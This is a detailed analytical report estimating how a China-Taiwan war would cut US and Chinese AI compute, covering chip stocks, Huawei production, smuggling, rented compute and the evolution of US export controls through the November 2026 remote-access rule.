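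The most direct forecast is a play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* It put the chance at 18% in a copy from December 2025. The market will settle only if a war happens, and traders had staked just a few hundred units of play money on it. The forecast therefore shows little more than that a handful of people thought a war would probably not speed up AI.

The case for the 18% is that a war would bring huge military spending on AI. Governments could pay for researchers, data centres and new chip factories. If financial markets fell, governments could also replace the outside investment that AI laboratories depend on heavily. But they could not buy chips that were not being made.

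A government could speed up one project by concentrating existing chips in it. Pooling the compute of the five best-supplied developers would give a single national project about 3.5 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, an increase that would take OpenAI less than a year at its recent growth rate. That could cancel much of the delay for that project, but it would take chips away from everyone else's research and customers. Military work would also compete for these chips, and a model that guides drones or sorts intelligence does not necessarily help anyone build a better general model. Wartime spending would therefore be more likely to shorten the delay than to make AI progress faster than it would have been without the chip loss, at least until new factories opened.

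## Would the United States or China lose more?

The United States would lose far more new compute than China but would probably still have several times as much in total. By the illustrative estimates below, the US would have nine to ten times China's AI compute at the start of 2027. That ratio would fall to about eight after one year of a cut-off and five after four years, whereas it would rise to about 17 within a year if there were no cut-off. China could overtake the US only if its own chip output grew very fast while US supply stayed close to its level in the first year of the cut-off.

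A simplified example shows how China could overtake the US. Suppose the US has 100 units of compute and adds 200 a year, 190 of them from Taiwan. China has 15 and adds 15 a year, 5 of them from Taiwan, and no chips fail in either country. If supply from Taiwan continues, after a year the US has 300 units and China has 30, a ratio of 10 to 1. If it stops, the US has 110 and China has 25, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. If US additions then stay at 10 a year while China's domestic additions double every year from 10, China passes the US in the fourth year of the cut-off.

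| End of year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 25 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 120 | 45 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 130 | 85 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 165 | 0.8 |

The first-year drop in the ratio comes almost entirely from the US losing 190 units. China overtakes the US later only because its output keeps doubling while US output never grows. The actual result depends on China's starting output and how fast each country's output grows.

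### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most detailed public count of the AI chips that Chinese companies had obtained or gained access to, by any route, by about the end of 2025. It counts about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world total if US and other customers shared none of them.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Made in Taiwan? |
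|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million | Yes |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million | Partly |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million | Yes |

Even Chinese-designed chips depended on Taiwan. Huawei's Ascend 910C made up more than half of that row, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC processor dies and South Korean memory in one. So Taiwan had made well over half the compute that Chinese companies were using, and possibly more than three-quarters.

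ChinaTalk also tried the opposite approach, estimating how much compute China's AI services and training runs would need, and again arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the workloads implied only about 560,000. The analyst multiplied that figure by five on the assumption that just 20% of China's chips were working at any moment. Assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million, and 10% would have given 5.6 million.

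Smuggling is hard to measure, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It combined two estimates. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that US prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted and assumed that investigators find roughly a quarter of the trade. The second was an estimate of sales by black-market dealers in China. The total is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, mainly because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more Blackwell chips. Trade records also suggest substantial smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

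Rented compute is the least certain part of the total. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. US law lets Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan, and says Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. That undercuts ChinaTalk's suggestion that such distant data centres are of little use for large training runs. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported in August that the US Commerce Department had started to map these rentals.

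In a war, China would probably lose its rented compute first. Smuggled chips would keep running in China, though without Nvidia's support. Chips in Malaysia or Japan would also keep running, but the US government could order American cloud companies to drop Chinese customers and press other owners to do the same. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies would lose more than a third of their compute that way, far more than they would lose to chip failures in a year. During a quarantine or a blockade without fighting, they might keep access to rented chips.

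### What China's official figure counts

China's government publishes a figure that sounds much bigger. The country had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second) at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on a Chinese computing conference.

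China's official total covers AI infrastructure in general, including specialised data centres, while the Top500 ranking covers mainly traditional supercomputers. Chip.pl's *Chiny trzymały tę informację w tajemnicy* (2026) explains that this is why an earlier official total, 1,882 EFLOPS, was more than 6,000 times the Top500 figure for China. The United States publishes no national total because private companies own much of the infrastructure.

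Reports of the 2,592 EFLOPS figure do not give the number format. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Chinese statistics on AI computing normally count 16-bit operations, which would make the figure equal to about 2.6 million H100s. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 1.3 million.

Reading China's official computing total as a 16-bit figure fits the other evidence better. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). At 16-bit precision, that would be about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rentals. The official figure is therefore believable, but it puts China's stock at only about a fifteenth of the world's.

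The capacity figure also measures peak speed, which is a poor guide to how much one project could use. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gave an average utilisation rate of 71.4% across all China's computing facilities, not just those for AI. Using that rate instead of 20% in ChinaTalk's second method would give under 800,000 H100-equivalents, so the two rates probably measure different things. A national platform that lets the government allocate computing work across regions could direct only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the total at the end of 2025. Large companies can direct their own clusters, but a wartime government would have to build much of the system needed to pool the country's chips.

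Three rough methods put China's stock of AI compute at the start of 2027 between 3 million and 5 million H100-equivalents. If the official total grows as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will reach about 3,000 EFLOPS, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Starting from about 2 million at the end of 2025 and adding Huawei's 2026 output, some output from other Chinese designers and another year of smuggling gives around 3.6 million. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, which would mean about 5 million for China and 38 million for the US. The calculations below use 4 million for China and 38 million for the US. These figures leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

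### What China can make without Taiwan

Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer, and SMIC makes most of its new processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Many of those Huawei chips depend on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
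| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 990,000 chips with Chinese memory are equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or about half an H100 each. Epoch AI expects the Korean stockpile to run out this year.

Processor dies are no longer the main limit on China's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. But SMIC is slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months on similar processes at TSMC. If China ordered more chips on the day a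 cut-off began, few would arrive for about eight months.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had assigned about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1% of what Nvidia would make that year if Taiwan's chips were not cut off. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running AI models for customers, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

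Other designers add some output, but they compete with Huawei for the same suppliers. Cambricon, one of the largest, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, which require SMIC wafers and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Those 500,000 chips would equal about 130,000 H100s if they matched the average computing power of Cambricon's past chips. From all these sources, China might make about 1 million H100-equivalents without Taiwan in 2027.

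Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A chip shortage could narrow this gap, because laboratories with no other choice would find and fix the faults in Huawei's software.

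Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using TSMC and other foreign foundries for their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Sherry Hsiao takes this as a sign that Beijing expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan, and argues that if Beijing wanted the island for its chip plants, it would not push Chinese companies away from them. The regulators could have other motives, such as giving SMIC more customers. The proposal also implies that some Chinese designers still use foreign foundries, so the estimate of 1 million may be a little high. A ban would hurt those designers now, but China would have less to lose if Taiwan's chips were cut off later.

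### The comparison with current estimates

The next table is an illustrative comparison of the two countries, in millions of H100-equivalents. If the US received 72% of the 83 million that designers would otherwise sell in 2027, its planned additions would be 60 million. In the first year of a cut-off, factories outside Taiwan might still supply about 5 million, and the US would add about 4 million if it received three-quarters of them. China's additions are guessed to be 2 million, half of them Chinese chips and half chips made in Taiwan that were bought or smuggled. The table again uses a 5% annual failure rate for each country's stock.

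| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of 2027 | 38 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Planned additions that need Taiwan | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| Additions that would still arrive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Stock after a year without a cut-off | 96 | 6 | 17 |
| Stock after a year with a cut-off | 40 | 5 | 8.4 |

The US loses 93% of its planned additions and China loses half. Yet after a year of cut-off, the ratio of US to Chinese compute is only slightly below its starting point, because both countries add little to their existing stocks. If each country's training compute scaled with its stock, a US lead of 8.4 to 1 instead of 17 to 1 would put China about 4.5 points closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gain is less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

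In the first year, licensed sales made before a cut-off would help China more than the cut-off itself would. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that one US rule could permit sales to China of up to 1 million chips, mostly Nvidia H200s. Each H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so a million would raise China's chip stock by a quarter.

Over several years, the result depends on how fast each side can build. If the US again gets three-quarters of the estimated output of factories outside Taiwan, it would add about 4 million in the first year, 8 million in the second, 19 million in the third (an interpolated figure) and 32 million in the fourth. The next table shows the US lead after four years under that recovery and under one where US additions never exceed 4 million a year.

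| China's stock after four years | US lead if its factories recover | US lead if additions stay at 4 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Chinese forecast) | 9.2 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 18 million (output doubles yearly from 1 million) | 5.2 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 27 million (output reaches 15 million a year) | 3.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

China does not pass the US within four years in any of these cases. If US additions stayed flat and China's output kept doubling, China would pass in the sixth year. It would pass in the fifth with the faster Chinese growth. China overtakes sooner in the round-number example because that example is based on first-year Chinese domestic output equal to 10% of the US stock, while current estimates are below 3%.

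The Chinese forecast comes from an official at a state research centre, who expected nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030. That is about 40% growth a year and includes any chips China imports. The 15 million figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range for Huawei in 2030, which uses optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. Both US columns could be too optimistic if packaging outside Taiwan fell far short. But China would catch up only if American packaging stayed stalled for about five years, which seems unlikely because the whole industry would be trying to fix it.

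### Who loses most?

Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, because the American AI industry depends on the island's factories and Xi Jinping's claim to Taiwan does not. The estimates of how many chips each country would lose strongly support this view. But China would not necessarily come out ahead, because the United States could lose 56 million H100-equivalents and still have eight times as many as China.

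An online forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that the US would keep its lead. China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, and in a war the US would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smugglers. The US would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. The post presents this conclusion as uncertain and says it depends on whether US or Chinese production grows faster, which nobody had modelled properly.

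Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, reaches a much gloomier result for the US. It simulates two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In May 2025, the American company has about nine times the Chinese company's compute. In the simulation, Taiwan's factories are lost in November 2026, a date that has now passed without an invasion, and the American company's supply of new chips falls to as little as an eighteenth. Even when the US government gives the American company its rivals' chips, the Chinese company catches up in total computation by late 2028. Without those chips, the American company loses its lead by early 2028.

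The simulation gets this result because it assumes the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion. But Taiwan made many of the chips behind China's past growth in compute. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei rises only from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, far less than fivefold growth a year. The post is still a useful warning about what would happen if China's chip industry grew much faster than analysts expect.

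Outside AI, China probably has more to lose. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and found that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to shocks in chip supply. Bloomberg Economics also expects a war to shrink China's economy more than America's. A weaker economy would leave the Chinese government less money for chip factories, though the government could still prioritize them over other spending.

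### What could overturn the estimates

**Attacks on factories and data centres.** China could use cyberattacks to disable American chip plants, and the US might do the same to Chinese plants or bomb them. If both countries stopped making chips altogether, the US would keep its lead of nine or ten to one in existing stock. Data centres are harder to knock out as a group. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, holds only about 3% of US compute, so losing it would cripple one developer without changing the national balance much. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*), about 7% of Colossus 2's total.

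Estimates of China's chip output assume that SMIC and CXMT keep getting foreign chemicals and spare parts. In a war, Japan, the main source of high-end photoresist, could stop supplying Chinese plants, and so could the Netherlands and the US. SMIC's output could then fall within months as its stocks ran down, and China's growth rate would matter much less. China dominates the supply of gallium and rare earths, has restricted their export before, and could retaliate by withholding them. That would slow new factories in the US and allied countries, but US plants could probably find other sources faster than China could replace Japanese photoresist.

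If China captured Taiwan's chip plants, they would probably make few leading-edge chips, but China might get access to working plants through coercion or a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that Washington could loosen export controls, or even share TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for peace. A tenth of the chips planned for 2027 would be about 8 million H100-equivalents, eight times what China might make for itself that year. If China received that many each year and US additions stayed at 4 million, China would pass the US in total AI computing power in the sixth year, even if its own output never grew. Chinese access to Taiwan's plants would be easier for the US to prevent than anything else that could upset the balance, because TSMC's plants could not run for long without American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

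### Allied countries

US allies would lose a lot and have little compute to fall back on. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the UK, Germany and Japan already had only marginal shares of the world's AI supercomputers. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut output by 14.7% in Japan, 10.9% in the European Union and 6.1% in the UK. European and Japanese companies rent much of their AI computing from American cloud companies. In a chip shortage, those cloud companies would have to choose between customers at home and abroad, possibly under orders from Washington. Allies would have some bargaining power because new American factories would need Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist, and the chips they made would need South Korean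 memory.

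## What do export controls restrict today, and how far do they rely on Taiwan?

US export controls restrict China's access to finished AI chips, to foreign foundries that could make Chinese designs, and to machines for making chips in China. The foundry restriction relies most directly on Taiwan, because only a foundry can refuse to make a Chinese company's own design, and for advanced AI chips that foundry is usually TSMC. Orders for finished chips and machines can be refused outside Taiwan, by companies such as Nvidia in California and ASML in the Netherlands.

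The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. Most of the limits on China also apply to Macau and to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

### What the rules count

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence.

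A speed limit alone is easy to get round, because a buyer can link many chips that each fall just below it. The October 2022 rules therefore also counted the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links for Chinese customers. A year later BIS replaced the link test with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 now need a licence if their density is 5.92 or higher. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need a die of at least 676 mm² to stay below that density. It would be nearly as large as an H100 but only about a quarter as fast, which makes it a poor product.

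The European Union uses the same two measures with slightly different limits. Since 20 November 2026 its control list has covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if they reach the same density, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Faster chips were already on the list.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

An AI chip can go from a Taiwanese foundry to a Taiwanese server maker and on to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if a foreign factory made it on a US-designed machine. TSMC's plants use American machines, so the rule covers its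 advanced chips.

The US government applied this rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. The October 2022 package added two broader versions, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, that apply regardless of the customer (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*). A chip also stays under US law after a company builds it into a server.

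BIS combines these limits on goods with lists of buyers. The best known is the Entity List, which includes Huawei and SMIC. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company almost anything that falls under US law. Because the list names specific companies, a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary or a new firm. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change two months later as part of a truce with Beijing. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

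The gap matters less for advanced AI chips, because BIS looks at where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Since October 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has needed the same licence as its parent in Beijing, whether or not either is on a list. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that again addressed Chinese-owned firms abroad.

### Chipmaking tools

The controls on tools aim to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. The October 2022 rules covered US equipment for advanced Chinese chip plants and barred US citizens and companies from supporting such plants without a licence. This hurt even plants that already had their equipment, because they lost the American engineers who serviced it.

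American rules alone could not restrict all the important chipmaking equipment, because the most important lithography machines come from ASML and many other tools come from Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The Dutch government widened its list in 2024 and 2025. BIS added more equipment to its own list in October 2023, apparently to match Japan and the Netherlands.

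A further US rule in December 2024 reached foreign tools that contain any chip made with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters to presume that all chipmaking tools contain one. Read literally, the rule covers nearly every such tool in the world, but BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. It therefore falls mainly on toolmakers in places such as South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. The same package restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

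The three governments do not always agree on how strict the controls should be. Servicing is one of the harder questions because Chinese plants still run many ASML machines bought before the limits. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking hardware. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill would limit China's access to "the most critical machines and parts" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

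US rules on chipmaking tools also apply to Taiwanese and Korean companies in China. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix used to have blanket permission to bring US equipment to their Chinese plants. Washington withdrew it in 2025, and TSMC's permission for its Nanjing plant ended on 31 December. Commerce said it would license enough equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). The Nanjing plant makes chips at 12 nm and older processes, so it has little direct role in AI. But it does show how much TSMC depends on American suppliers, since Tom's Hardware found no Chinese company able to supply lithography machines for 16 nm production (*U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs*, 2025).

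### From a near ban to licensed sales

The chip rules have tightened and loosened several times since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and US engineers' help |
| October 2023 | Density test for chips, licences for more than 40 countries, and coverage of Chinese firms' foreign branches |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and on foreign tools containing US-linked chips |
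| January 2025 | Checks on foundry customers, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits for most countries |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting compute to Chinese companies, stricter foundry checks, and formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny a licence for any advanced AI chip bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 (TPP 15,832) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) fit within those limits, but Nvidia's B200, an early Blackwell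 chip, exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

The exporter has to certify several things before BIS will consider a licence:

- The United States has enough of the chip, so that sales to China will not delay any American order.
- Making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for US users.
- Shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
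- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US users, for example, it could send China no more than 200,000. The condition on foundry capacity mostly concerns TSMC, and it is the hardest to meet if read strictly. TSMC's 5/4 nm lines, which make both the H200 and Blackwell, were full by mid-2026, so nearly every new H200 wafer for China would take a slot that another customer wanted. Nvidia could avoid the problem by selling chips it had already made, or by showing that the displaced customer was not supplying US users.

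The rule covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. A licensed H200 therefore travels from TSMC to the United States for inspection and then to China, and the US government takes a 25% charge on the way, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The inspection doesn't require Taiwan's customs service.

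BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. Mast used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the figures on 19 November. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for about 31% of the approved chips, and the Pentagon lists all of them as linked to China's military.

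Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). The disclosures marked several of the largest orders "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

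The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* summarises the dispute over licensed sales of H200s to China. Supporters argue that access to these chips would weaken China's drive to replace Nvidia, while the newest American chips would stay out of reach. Opponents reply that H200s would fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers can't yet close. Deliveries so far have been too small to test either argument.

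Several members of Congress want to write the limits into law so that an administration cannot change them alone. Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for certain AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The committee approved the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). An earlier proposal to give American buyers first claim on AI chips was dropped from the defence law for 2026, though the January rule contains a similar condition. A committee vote is an early step, and any of these bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

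### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes it as an attempt to close the remaining ways for Chinese companies to get advanced compute: renting it abroad, diverting chips through other countries, or having a foreign foundry make chips they designed.

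To limit renting, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent gained access to in Japan would be at least 45 times the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chip sellers must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide that information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese users.

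The new limit does not cover data centres inside the United States, because no export takes place there. It may be challenged in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered cases where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, an interpretation that could expose data centres to penalties for past business.

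BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to make diversion harder. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies.

The limits on foreign foundries depend most on Taiwan, and they follow from a failure at TSMC two years earlier.

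### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC had not knowingly supplied the company since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

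CSIS, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, and a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, put the number at nearly three million. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

This could happen without TSMC breaking its own rules. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the order, and a foundry can see a chip's layout without knowing who will use the chip. A legitimate customer can send its dies to another company for packaging, and that company can pass them to someone else. The evidence came from a finished product, after the dies had left Taiwan.

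### One Chinese order, before and after

Suppose a Chinese company with no listed owners designs a 7 nm AI processor and asks TSMC to make it. Before 2025, TSMC would have checked the customer's name and relied heavily on what the customer said about the chip's performance and purpose. An order could pass if the declared performance was below the US limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies, from January 2025, to presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or finer was a data-centre chip that needed a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the presumption could be overcome if the designer was on a US list of approved designers or qualified as an "authorized" one. It could also be overcome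 if the foundry packaged the die itself, outside China, and attested to the characteristics of the finished chip, or if a packaging company with US approval did the same.

The Chinese company in the example could not get onto the approved list, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek but no mainland firm. It could still receive a processor without a licence if TSMC or an approved packager counted the transistors and confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion. An H100 has about 80 billion. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process this way or through similar arrangements until November 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report. Reuters could not confirm how those chips were made.

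Since 19 November, BIS has not let TSMC's own measurements or a packager's attestation clear orders from designers based in China or with a Chinese parent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TSMC would stop this order until someone obtained a US licence. Two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters that affected customers could generally use only the older 28 and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. At 28 nm, the design would be far slower and use much more power.

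The company might try to order through a subsidiary in Singapore or an agent in Germany. TSMC's guidance now calls for closer checks on a customer's location, parent company, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also cover intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Under these rules Sophgo's order would need a licence because of where Sophgo is based, whatever it told TSMC about the chip. A company with no visible Chinese owner would be harder to detect. BIS has partly addressed this problem by requiring a licence for advanced data-centre chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the destination.

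Under this strict rule, a 5 nm phone processor faces the same presumption as an AI chip. TSMC and Samsung paused some deliveries of smartphone chips to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, which they expected to receive, according to a Financial Times report in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China while it reviewed their status. Designers from Taiwan and many US allies can count as authorised for 180 days after they apply for approval, and they have until 31 December 2026 to apply (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status*, 2026). Israeli designers don't qualify for this interim status, so they need full approval before they count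 as authorised.

### Taiwan's own law

TSMC applies these checks because US law requires them. Taiwan's law is much weaker. Its control list for China covers 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment but no chips, and violations carry no criminal penalties, according to the broadcaster PTS's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). Taiwan also separately limits what its companies make in China or supply to Chinese firms, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers (Reuters, *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology*, 2025). A Taiwanese trader who sends Nvidia servers to an unlisted Chinese company may be breaking American law but not Taiwan's export law.

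That gap matters because Taiwanese companies build so many of the world's AI servers. Prosecutors in Keelung charged a group with illegally sending Super Micro servers to China. PTS reported that eight people were indicted, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported nine. Taiwanese prosecutors have had to use other local laws in such cases because the export itself was not a crime. US prosecutors separately accuse three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, of smuggling servers worth $2.5 billion.

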